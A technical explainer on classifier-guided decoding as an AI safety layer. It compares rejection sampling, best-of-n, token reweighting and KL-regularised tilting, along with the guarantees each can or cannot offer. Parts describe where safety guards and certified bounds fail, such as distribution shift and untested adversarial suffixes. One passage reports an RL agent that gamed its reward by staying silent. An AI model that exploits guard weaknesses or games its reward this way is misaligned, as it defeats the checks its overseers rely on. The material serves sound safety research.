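# What classifier-guided decoding can and cannot guarantee as a safety layer

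## How a classifier can steer or filter a language model, and what a guarantee would be

Classifier-guided decoding is a family of methods for controlling a language model's text as the model generates it, without changing the model. A second model, a classifier, scores the text for safety, and the score determines what reaches the user. The appeal is largely practical, because developers can replace a classifier on its own, whereas retraining a large model is expensive and has to be repeated whenever the rules or the model change.

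A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

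For a fixed prompt, the *base model*, meaning the model being controlled, defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. It is called "base" because the control is added on top of it, and it may already have had safety training. The *guide classifier*, or guide, takes the prompt and a response, or the beginning of one, and returns a score that can be read as an estimate of the probability that the response is safe.

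### One request and four uses of the score

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. To keep the arithmetic simple, the base model has only four possible answers. The table shows invented probabilities and scores for these answers, and how often the user would see each one under four ways of using the score.

| Answer | Guide's score | Base model | Block | Draw again | Best of 4 | Reweight tokens |
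|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to the owner" | 0.98 | 60% | 60% | 66.7% | 40.8% | 66.4% |
| "Call the council" | 0.99 | 20% | 20% | 22.2% | 59.0% | 22.4% |
| "Put a note through the door" | 0.97 | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 0.15% | 11.0% |
| "Put poison in its food" | 0.02 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| (refusal) | – | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest use of the classifier is to block responses. The system scores each finished response and sends a refusal instead if the score is below a threshold, here 0.5. At this threshold, one user in ten gets a refusal to an innocent question.

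Drawing again, or *rejection sampling*, discards each failed response and samples a new one from the base model until one passes. In the example, this takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, draws on average. The acceptable answers keep their original proportions of six to two to one. The average number of draws rises when the base model gives little probability to acceptable answers, because most draws are then rejected.

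*Best-of-n* draws a fixed number of responses and returns the one with the highest score. With four draws, it returns the poison answer only if all four draws produce it, which happens once in ten thousand times. As a side effect, the method raises the share of "Call the council" from 20% to 59% because that answer scores 0.01 higher than "Talk to the owner", a difference with no bearing on safety.

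Reweighting, the main form of *guided decoding*, acts before the response is complete. In the example, the first token is "Talk" with probability 60%, "Call" with 20% and "Put" with 20%. "Put" is a harmless word, but half of the responses that begin with it end in poison, so a useful score for a partial response has to reflect how the text is likely to end. The ideal score is the *value function*, which is the probability that a partial response will end safely if the base model finishes it. If the guide's scores are right, the value of "Put" is the average of 0.97 and 0.02, about 0.5. The system multiplies each token's probability by its value, rescales the results so that they sum to one, draws a token, and repeats this at the next position. The poison answer still has a probability of 0.2% because a score of 0.02 reduces its probability, but not to zero.

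*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter variant that filters tokens. It gives probability zero to every token whose value falls below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the dog example, a threshold of 0.6 would remove "Put", which would also rule out the harmless note.

Nobody has the true value function for a real model, because computing it would mean adding up every possible continuation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is typically intractable. Developers instead let the base model finish many partial responses, record how each one ends, and train a classifier to predict the result.

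### Mistakes, and distance from the base model

The guide can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a harmful response that the guide accepts. For example, if the base model had written "Make sure it never barks again", a guide that looks for violent words might have scored it 0.9. A *false alarm* is a safe response that the guide rejects or alters, such as "Check that nobody has poisoned the dog". Raising the threshold reduces false passes but increases false alarms. A false alarm does not always end in a refusal. Einbinder and colleagues count any safe response that the method changes as an unnecessary intervention, because the change may damage qualities the safety score does not measure, such as helpfulness or style.

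*KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on how far the controlled distribution has moved from the base model's. For each possible response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the base model answers safely 90% of the time and harmfully 10% of the time, and some method shifts the split to 99% and 1%. The divergence is

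0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats.

A divergence of zero would mean that nothing had changed. Grouping all safe answers together hides any shifts in probability among them, so the divergence over individual responses can be much larger. Over the four separate dog answers, the divergence is 0.11 nats for drawing again and 0.47 for best of four, and most of the latter comes from making the council answer more likely.

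### Where the methods came from

The early methods were designed to produce summaries people preferred or text with a chosen attribute, not to provide provable safety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, and used it mainly for reinforcement learning. As a simple alternative that needed no further training, it also drew between 8 and 512 summaries and kept the one with the highest score. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) aimed to generate text with a chosen attribute, such as formality or a topic. Rejection sampling would work in principle but could be very inefficient, so *FUDGE* applied a classifier at each token instead. It trained the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, then multiplied that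 prediction into the next-token probabilities. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combined both approaches in one framework based on the value function, and added a hybrid that generates text in short blocks, choosing the best of several candidates for each block. In its experiments, the hybrid reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used a cruder rule, which takes the most likely next tokens, adds a weighted reward to the model's own output for each, and chooses by the total. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still used rejection sampling, best-of-n and ARGS as standard baselines.

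### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Yang and Klein acknowledged that FUDGE "cannot fully guarantee" the attribute it aims for, because its classifier only estimates whether the finished text will have that attribute and because FUDGE chooses from only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. One of their tasks was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in correct metre. The unguided model never succeeded, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. They noted that a different design could reach 100% on this task because metre and rhyme are "prefix-checkable", meaning that a program can check each word before choosing it and exclude any that breaks the rule.

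An *exclusion guarantee* means that certain outputs have probability zero. A filter for a list of banned strings can provide one for any prompt. So can rejection sampling, provided the system refuses when it runs out of attempts instead of releasing its last draw. But rejection sampling excludes only the responses that the guide rejects, so the guarantee doesn't cover false passes, which are unsafe responses that the guide accepts.

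An *average bound* limits the rate of harm across prompts and the model's random draws. Einbinder and colleagues prove a result that implies one. If the guide had the true value function and the system removed every token with a value below 0.9, each response would keep at least a 90% chance of ending safely. Up to 10% of responses could still be harmful, and the bound doesn't limit how harmful they are. When harm is measured by degree, a limit of 10 on the average harm score allows ninety-nine responses that score 0 and one that scores 1,000.

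A *calibration bound* limits an error rate on data like the data used to set the threshold. The usual tool is conformal risk control, which *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes as suitable for any bounded loss, including the rate of safety violations. Developers collect labelled cases and choose the most permissive threshold at which the observed harm, plus a small allowance for sample size, stays within a budget. *CORA* (2026) applies this to software agents that operate a phone's screen. With a budget of 1% and 999 calibration actions, its rule permits a threshold that lets nine harmful actions through, because it adds one to the count as the allowance. The method doesn't require knowing how the models work inside, but it does require *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases and could have been any one of them.

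Such a bound can mislead in three ways. First, it may not measure what it seems to. CORA's budget is described as allowing at most 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful, but the formula averages over all proposed actions and counts the withheld ones as harmless. If the system withheld nine actions in ten, up to 10% of those it carried out could be harmful. Second, an average can hide high error rates on some topics. The overall rate is 1% if one topic in twenty has a 20% rate and the rest have none. Calibrating separately for every kind of case doesn't generally solve this, since exact guarantees for each kind are usually impossible with finite data, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Third, the source of the cases may change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested this on tasks such as extracting names and answering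 questions. Where the model's unfiltered error rate was above the target, thresholds carried over from one dataset to another missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were not safety tasks, but safety bounds of this kind also assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data.

A *worst-case bound* holds for every possible prompt, including one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives such a bound for chatbots that should stay on a single subject. It uses a second language model as a guide, which is trained only on text about that subject and is not given the prompt. The system releases a response only if the base model's probability for it is at most a set multiple of the guide's. An attacker can make the base model more likely to produce an off-topic response,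 but no prompt can change the guide's probability, which caps how often the response can appear. The cap applies to each forbidden response separately. If a billion wordings of the same bad advice are each capped at one in a billion, the caps add up to one, so they don't limit the total probability of giving that advice. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this total is impractical to compute.

A worst-case bound on the total probability of harm would be the strongest of these guarantees, because it would hold for any mix of prompts and so would also imply the average and calibration bounds. An exclusion guarantee that holds for every prompt is stricter within its scope, because it requires a probability of zero rather than a small one, but it covers only what the check can recognise.

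Different kinds of safety claims are easy to confuse because they all use the words "safe" and "guaranteed". Readers may, for example, apply a theorem about an ideal system to the program that approximates it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal solution of a certain decision problem keeps every response within a safety budget with probability one, provided a solution with finite cost exists. The paper's program, InferenceGuard, approximates that solution by searching a limited number of continuations. In tests, it kept 100% of responses within budget for Beaver-7B, a model with prior safety training, and 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without it. The paper leaves jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety measures, to future work.

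Other guarantees are weaker than they sound because of how they define harm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers "certified" safety for an algorithm that checks a response claim by claim and backtracks when the guide flags a claim as unsafe. The certificate is a calibration bound, not the worst-case bound that "certified" suggests. Kang, Chen and Li tested the algorithm on prompts with adversarial suffixes, but they optimised those suffixes against the base model, not the guide. The certificate also defines risk as one minus the guide's own probability of "safe", so a harmful answer that the guide scores at 0.98 adds only 0.02 to the certified risk.

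## What a perfect classifier would achieve, and how many samples it would take

Suppose the classifier scores every safe response 1 and every harmful one 0. No real classifier is this good, but under this assumption any remaining problem comes from the sampling, so a better classifier would not fix it.

With a perfect classifier, the three harmless answers in the dog example score 1 and the poison answer scores 0. Drawing again and reweighting tokens then both give the harmless answers shares of 66.7%, 22.2% and 11.1%. Best of four comes very close to these shares if it breaks ties at random, because it returns the poison answer only when all four draws are the poison answer.

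### The closest safe distribution

These shares are an example of the *conditioned distribution*. To form it, delete the harmful responses from the base model's distribution and scale up the rest until they sum to one. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of a response y to some fixed prompt, and s for the total probability of all safe responses, which is 0.9 in the example. Then

p_safe(y) = p(y) / s if y is safe, and 0 otherwise.

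Many other distributions are just as safe. A system that answers "Call the council" every time is one of them. The case for the conditioned distribution is that, of all the perfectly safe distributions, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. To see why, let q be any distribution that gives probability only to safe responses. On those responses p(y) equals s × p_safe(y), and substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

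KL(q ‖ p) = ln(1/s) + KL(q ‖ p_safe).

The first term, ln(1/s), does not depend on q, and the second is never negative, so their sum is at least ln(1/s) for every perfectly safe system. The second term is zero only when q is the conditioned distribution. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model whose responses pass through a safety filter. The result is also a special case of a theorem from information geometry that *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied to language models.

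For the dog question, the minimum is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Always answering "Call the council" requires ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, and the extra 1.50 nats add no safety.

Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on side effects. For any other quality scored from 0 to 1, such as correctness, the average under the conditioned distribution differs from the average under the base model by at most 1 − s. If the base model is safe 90% of the time, removing the harmful responses can change average correctness by at most 0.1. For a prompt where s is close to 0, the limit is close to 1 and rules out almost no change.

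### Paying for safety with distance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has a softer goal. Instead of forbidding anything, it maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The number β sets the price of distance. The best possible q is a *tilted distribution*, which multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward r(y):

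p_β(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof resembles the previous one. Solving this formula for p(y) and substituting it into the goal turns the goal into β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_β). Only the last term depends on q, so the tilted distribution is optimal, and any other distribution falls short by β times its divergence from it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

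With a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for harmful ones, the dog question gives these results:

| β | Harmful share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.061 |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.105 |
| conditioned distribution | 0 | 0.105 |

As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the conditioned one. But for any β above zero, the poison answer keeps some probability, so tilting cannot guarantee that the answer is excluded, even when the guide is perfect.

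The right target distribution depends on the requirement. The theorem in Khalifa and colleagues shows that a requirement on every text, such as that it be about sport, leads to the conditioned distribution, while a requirement on the average, such as that half of all texts mention a woman, leads to an exponential tilt. A developer who wants no harmful responses should therefore aim for the conditioned distribution. One who accepts a rate of 1%, which in the dog example means telling one user in a hundred to poison a dog, can use a tilt with β of about 0.42. The tilted distribution's KL divergence from the original model is then 0.071 nats, the figure computed earlier for a split of 99 to 1, which is about a third less than the conditioned distribution's.

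### Drawing from the target one token at a time

Khalifa and colleagues stress that writing down a target distribution does not provide a way to sample from it. The formula for the conditioned distribution contains s, a sum over all safe responses, which nobody can list. Rejection sampling avoids this sum because it only has to judge whether each sampled response is safe, but it must generate each response in full before judging it.

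The value function makes it possible to work token by token without any loss of accuracy. Write V(prefix) for the value of a given beginning, its chance of a safe ending. For the empty prefix, V is simply s. In the conditioned distribution, the responses that start with a certain prefix have a total probability of p(prefix) × V(prefix) / s. Dividing the total for a prefix plus one more token by the total for the prefix alone gives

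target probability of the token = base probability of the token × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix).

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this identity for any non-negative weighting of responses and credit an earlier version to Yang and Klein, who derived it from Bayes' rule. Over a whole response, the values cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves p(y)/s, which is exactly the target.

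In the dog example, V is 0.9 at the start and 0.5 after "Put". The probability of "Put" falls from 20% to 20% × 0.5/0.9, or 11.1%. After "Put", the probability of the continuation about a note rises from 50% to 50% × 1/0.5, or 100%. The harmless note therefore ends up with a probability of 11.1%, as it should.

The result holds only for this particular function, and other reasonable-looking guides distort the output without making a single mistake. A guide that checks only whether a partial response *can* still end safely would let "Put" through at its full 20% and then block the poison, giving the note 20% where the target has 11.1%. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that a yes-or-no guide of this kind does not in general sample the conditioned distribution. For example, Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language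 model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e" and discarded every token that contained one. In one story, a character wants to buy "hamburgars", presumably because the filter passed the start of the word and then left no correct way to finish it.

A similar mistake is possible with tilted targets. Their value function has to be the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings. Einbinder and colleagues say that several existing methods instead take the exponential of the average safety. At β = 0.2, the correct version gives "Put" a probability of 11.2%, and the shortcut gives it 2.0%. The shortcut treats an even chance of a good or bad ending as if every ending were half bad, so it makes the harmless note too unlikely.

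### What the samples cost

*Coverage* describes how much probability the base model gives to the desired responses. Rohatgi and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and under the base model, so a high number means poor coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of this ratio under the target. For the conditioned distribution, the two measures are equal because every safe response has the same ratio, 1/s. Rejection sampling also has to draw an average of 1/s full responses.

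Each token also has a ratio of this kind, and the ratios along a safe response multiply to 1/s. Full rejection needs that many draws on average, because one bad token means discarding the whole response. A sampler that uses the value function can redraw a single token and keep everything before it, so the draws needed for each token add up instead of multiplying. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the ratio for whole responses can reach 2 to the power of the response's length in tokens even when no token's ratio exceeds 2.

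Their simplest example shows how large the gap can become. A model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with probability one third, and a string is safe if it contains no c. A string of length H is safe with probability (2/3)^H. For a partial string without a c, the value is 2/3 to the power of the number of letters still to come. Adding an a or a b therefore raises the value by a factor of 1.5, and adding a c lowers it to zero, so the next letter should be a or b with probability one half each and never c. The program achieves this by drawing a letter from the model and redrawing whenever it gets a c, which takes 1.5 draws per letter on average.

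| Length | Safe share | Full strings drawn | Letters in those strings | Letters drawn with the value function | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 58 | 577 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 75 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 150 | 40.5 |

Both methods produce the same distribution, in which every string of a's and b's is equally likely, so they have the same divergence from the base model. They differ only in how many letters they generate along the way. Stopping each attempt at the first c would help full rejection less than one might expect, because the program would still have to start again from nothing. At length 10 it reduces the average from 577 letters to 170, but at length 100 the average is still about 10¹⁸.

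The example favors token-level sampling, since the danger is spread evenly over the string and a formula gives the value. Full rejection may well be better for a prompt where the base model is already mostly safe. With s = 0.9 and 200-token responses, full rejection generates about 222 tokens and consults the guide 1.1 times on average. Token-level sampling generates at least 200 tokens and consults the guide for every one. It may also have to score many candidates for each position. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and Rohatgi and colleagues scored 32 sampled candidates per step instead of all of them, which makes the method approximate again.

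A cleverer algorithm that still judges only complete responses cannot, in general, overcome poor coverage. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to the coverage ratio. In their proof, a small set of good responses is placed at random among all the others. Until the algorithm draws one of them, it cannot distinguish this situation from one with no good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related bound for algorithms that learn from rewards as they sample. The number of samples they need also grows with the coverage ratio, up to a cap that depends on β, unless they query the reward for a large part of all possible responses. These are worst-case results, so a faster method could still exist for some particular kind of text.

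### Why nobody has the true value function

Using the value function reduces the number of draws needed from exponential to modest. For a language model, however, computing the value function from its definition requires summing over exponentially many continuations. Qwen2.5-0.5B has more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible continuations of 32 tokens.

A perfect judge of finished responses does not solve this problem. Botta and colleagues prove that producing a valid text can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient method probably doesn't exist, even when checking a finished text is quick. Their proof uses the knapsack puzzle, where the task is to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to an exact total. Each token is a 1 or a 0, for taking or leaving the next number. A complete choice can be checked by adding it up, but it is hard to tell whether a partial choice can still reach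 the total, and a true value function would have to do that at every token.

The usual substitute is a classifier trained on the base model's own completions (rollouts). Rohatgi and colleagues note that it converges to the true value if the data are unlimited and the classifier is flexible enough to represent that value. Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts to train the predictors for their Shakespeare couplets. Rare outcomes are the hardest to learn. If a beginning has one chance in a thousand of ending safely, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred rollouts from it will all end badly, making the beginning look hopeless. Small errors in a learned value can also build up as the text gets longer.

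*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead approximates the language model's continuations with those of a simpler model. Its system, TRACE, uses a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of internal states and generates each token based on the current state. This structure allows an efficient, exact sum over all the simpler model's continuations, provided the guide's score is a product of one weight per token. In tests on GPT2-large and Gemma 2B, TRACE avoided toxic text better than methods based on reinforcement learning, trained guides or sampling, and added only about 10% to decoding time. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) refines the idea by using the language model to process the text so far and the simpler model only to model what comes next.

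The calculation in TRACE is exact only for the simpler model, and using one weight per token severely restricts a safety guide. Such a score ignores word order and context, so a low weight for "poison" would equally penalize advice to use it and a warning about it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes do not fully reduce to a product of per-token weights. Toxicity often depends on individual words, so it suits the method better than most kinds of harmful advice would.

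### When the base model has almost nothing safe to offer

Even with a true value function, the conditioned distribution exists only if the base model gives nonzero probability to a safe response, because its formula divides by s. Botta and colleagues define the task so that the algorithm must report failure if no valid text exists. Einbinder and colleagues assume in their theorems that some token always passes the threshold, so a working system needs a fallback for when none does.

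A very small s causes nearly the same difficulty. In the forbidden-letter experiment, only 6 of 10,000 unfiltered responses met the requirements, so full rejection would need about 1,700 draws per story on average. A system that refuses after N failed draws would do so with probability (1 − s)^N, which is 94% for N = 100. Filtering tokens did not always help. Rohatgi and colleagues report one run that took 148,251 steps to write 16 tokens, and they explain that the method can get stuck when nearly all the probability goes to tokens with an "e".

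An average over many prompts can hide the prompts that need many draws, because the number of draws depends on 1/s for each prompt separately. Lee and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 68% for the small model Qwen3-0.6B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The remaining safe share of 32% would mean about three draws per prompt if every prompt had the same share. If half of the prompts had a safe share of 60% and the other half 0.1%, the average share would be about 30%, but the average number of draws would be about 500.

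Lee and colleagues needed safe responses as training data, but they warn that direct sampling can yield few of them for harmful prompts. They therefore put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. This can make accepted responses more frequent, but it also changes their relative probabilities, so they no longer exactly follow the conditioned distribution. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence this adds, and the bound is small only if the instruction raises the probability of all safe responses by roughly the same factor.

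When safe responses are rare, a tilted target avoids the long search because almost all of its own responses are still harmful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its coverage ratio is at most exp(1/β), which follows from a bound in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. At β = 0.2 the ratio is at most about 148, however rare safe responses are. If the base model is safe once in a million times, the tilted distribution is safe only about 0.015% of the time.

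For a request that is itself harmful, nearly all safe responses are refusals. The conditioned distribution then amounts to a refusal in the base model's own words, and drawing a thousand responses to find one makes little sense when the system can send a fixed message without sampling. If the base model would never write that message, sending it gives an infinite KL divergence from the base model. Developers therefore can't use the argument for the closest safe distribution to decide when to send it, and have to choose the limit on the number of samples on other grounds. As long as the classifier is perfect and the system refuses at the limit, a low limit makes the system less useful but no less safe.

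## How far each method moves the model: the KL cost and what it bounds

A model that gives only safe responses must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/s) nats from the base model, where s is the probability that the base model's response is safe. Rejection sampling with a perfect guide achieves this minimum. Best-of-n usually moves the model further because it keeps choosing among responses that are already safe. Developers often give its KL divergence as a short formula that depends only on n.

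### The best-of-n formula and its correction

To derive the formula, rank all possible responses by the guide's score and replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the base model's probability that lies on responses scoring no higher. If no two responses tie and each one is very improbable, the percentile of a single draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio for the best of n draws, and the average of ln u for those draws is −1/n, so

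KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Stiennon et al. and several later groups used this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal et al. (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every extra draw can improve on the earlier ones, which fails when draws tie or repeat.

The difference can be large when the guide only passes or fails responses. In the dog example, if such a guide makes no mistakes and the system breaks ties at random, more draws can only remove the 10% of responses that are harmful, so the divergence levels off at 0.105 nats, the same as for the conditioned distribution. The table compares the formula with the exact divergence for this guide and for the original guide, which gave the four answers four different scores.

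| n | Formula (nats) | Dog example, four different scores | Dog example, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 0.105 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.61 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.61 | 0.105 |

With four different scores, the KL divergence levels off at 1.61 nats, its value when the model answers "Call the council" every time. Rounding the scores to pass or fail before choosing would reduce the divergence for best-of-four from 0.47 nats to 0.105 without making the poison answer more likely.

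The formula is usually close for long, varied responses. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two responses tie, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. They found the formula clearly too high by n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same few answers.

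With rejection sampling, a developer can estimate the KL cost from a log of how many draws each request took, without knowing any probabilities. For a run that takes M draws, the estimate uses the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw passes. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of this sum over many runs equals the KL divergence.

They also compared the two methods by win rate, which is how often the output outscores a fresh draw from the base model, counting ties as half a win. When ties are negligible, best-of-four has a win rate of 80% at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, while rejection sampling at the same divergence has a win rate of about 74%. But wins are based on the guide's own scores, so the comparison favours whichever method raises those scores more.

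### Two samplers that approach the optimal tilt

Two variants of best-of-n come close to the tilted distribution, which has the highest expected score for a given KL divergence from the original model. Both use only complete samples and their scores.

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the base model. As n grows with β fixed, the output approaches the tilted distribution for that β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the sampler's output is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, and that no bound can shrink faster than 1/n in general.

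At β = 0.2 this bound is about 37/n, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 nats would take about 3,700 draws. The bound covers the worst case. A sharper bound in the same paper depends on how much exp(score/β) varies across the base model's responses. For the dog question with a pass/fail guide, the sharper bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.027 nats with four draws. Guaranteeing a small gap takes more draws when high-scoring responses are rare, which is the coverage problem again.

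*Best-of-Poisson* keeps the rule of returning the top score but makes the number of draws random. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, add one so that there is always a response, and return the best of that many. Averaging uⁿ over the random n gives u × exp(μ(u − 1)) as the probability that the result falls below percentile u. The density is then

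(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)).

Apart from the factor μu + 1, this density has the exponential shape of a tilt, so Best-of-Poisson closely matches the optimal tilt. Khalaf and colleagues compared each setting with the optimal tilt that reaches the same average score, and found that the KL divergences differed by on the order of 0.001 nats and never by more than 0.007. With four draws on average, for example, Best-of-Poisson reaches an average percentile of 77.2% at a KL divergence of 0.495 nats, compared with 0.494 for the optimal tilt.

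Ordinary best-of-n is close to optimal. Best-of-four reaches an average percentile of 80% with a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, and the minimum for that percentile is 0.617. The main practical advantage of the Poisson version is finer control, since μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues assume that scores are evenly spread, which in practice means converting them to percentiles first. Their result therefore concerns the best tradeoff between KL divergence and percentile rank. A response at the 99th percentile may be no safer than one at the 60th if both are harmless, and then even the optimal tilt increases KL divergence for a difference that doesn't matter. A pass/fail guide violates the assumption because it gives many responses the same score.

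### Per-token divergences add up

Guided decoding changes the model a little at every token, and the *chain rule* for KL divergence gives the total. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probability is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over the controlled model's own responses gives

KL(response) = average KL at token 1 + average KL at token 2 + …

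Each average is over the beginnings that the controlled model writes. In the dog example, exact reweighting lowers the probability of "Put" from 20% to 11.1% and raises the probabilities of the other two first words proportionally, which adds 0.028 nats to the KL divergence. After "Put", it forces the harmless continuation, which has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The controlled model writes "Put" only 11.1% of the time, so this step adds 0.077 nats on average. The total is 0.105 nats, the same as for rejection sampling.

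Small changes per token can therefore add up to a large total. A guide that shifts each token by 0.01 nats shifts a 200-token response by 2 nats and a 1,000-token response by 10. Best-of-16 stays below 1.84 nats at any length. The hybrid of Mudgal and colleagues, which picks the best candidate for each block, falls between these two methods. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of ten blocks can shift the response by up to ten times 0.64, or 6.4 nats.

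*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a large model with a small trusted one to reduce the copying of copyrighted books. It sets a budget for the whole response that limits the distance from the trusted model, not from the large one, and uses the chain rule to turn that budget into allowances for each token. Tokens on which the two models agree use little of their allowance, and the rest carries over to later tokens. The tested settings range from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, and even the smallest adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens.

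In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token episode, or about 0.08 per token, was enough for the agent to learn to say nothing at all, because an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of the budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence.

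GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than a 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Longer episodes under the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but the 20-nat agent fell silent even more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence. They used reinforcement learning rather than guided decoding, but a guide that gives high scores to some odd pattern could use the same budget in the same way.

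### What a KL budget protects

A small KL divergence limits changes in typical behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the square root of KL/2. A KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.1. The limit rises to 0.23 at 0.105 nats and to 0.96 at the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, which allows almost any change.

For rare harms, a different calculation is needed. Suppose the base model produces some kind of harmful response with probability ε, and the controlled model produces it with probability q. Sorting all responses into two groups, harmful and other, can only lower the KL divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, and the same step gives

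KL ≥ q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/ε), plus (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − ε)), plus q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The middle part is never negative, and the last part is never below −ln 2. Dropping the first of these and replacing the second with its minimum leaves KL ≥ q ln(1/ε) − ln 2, or

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

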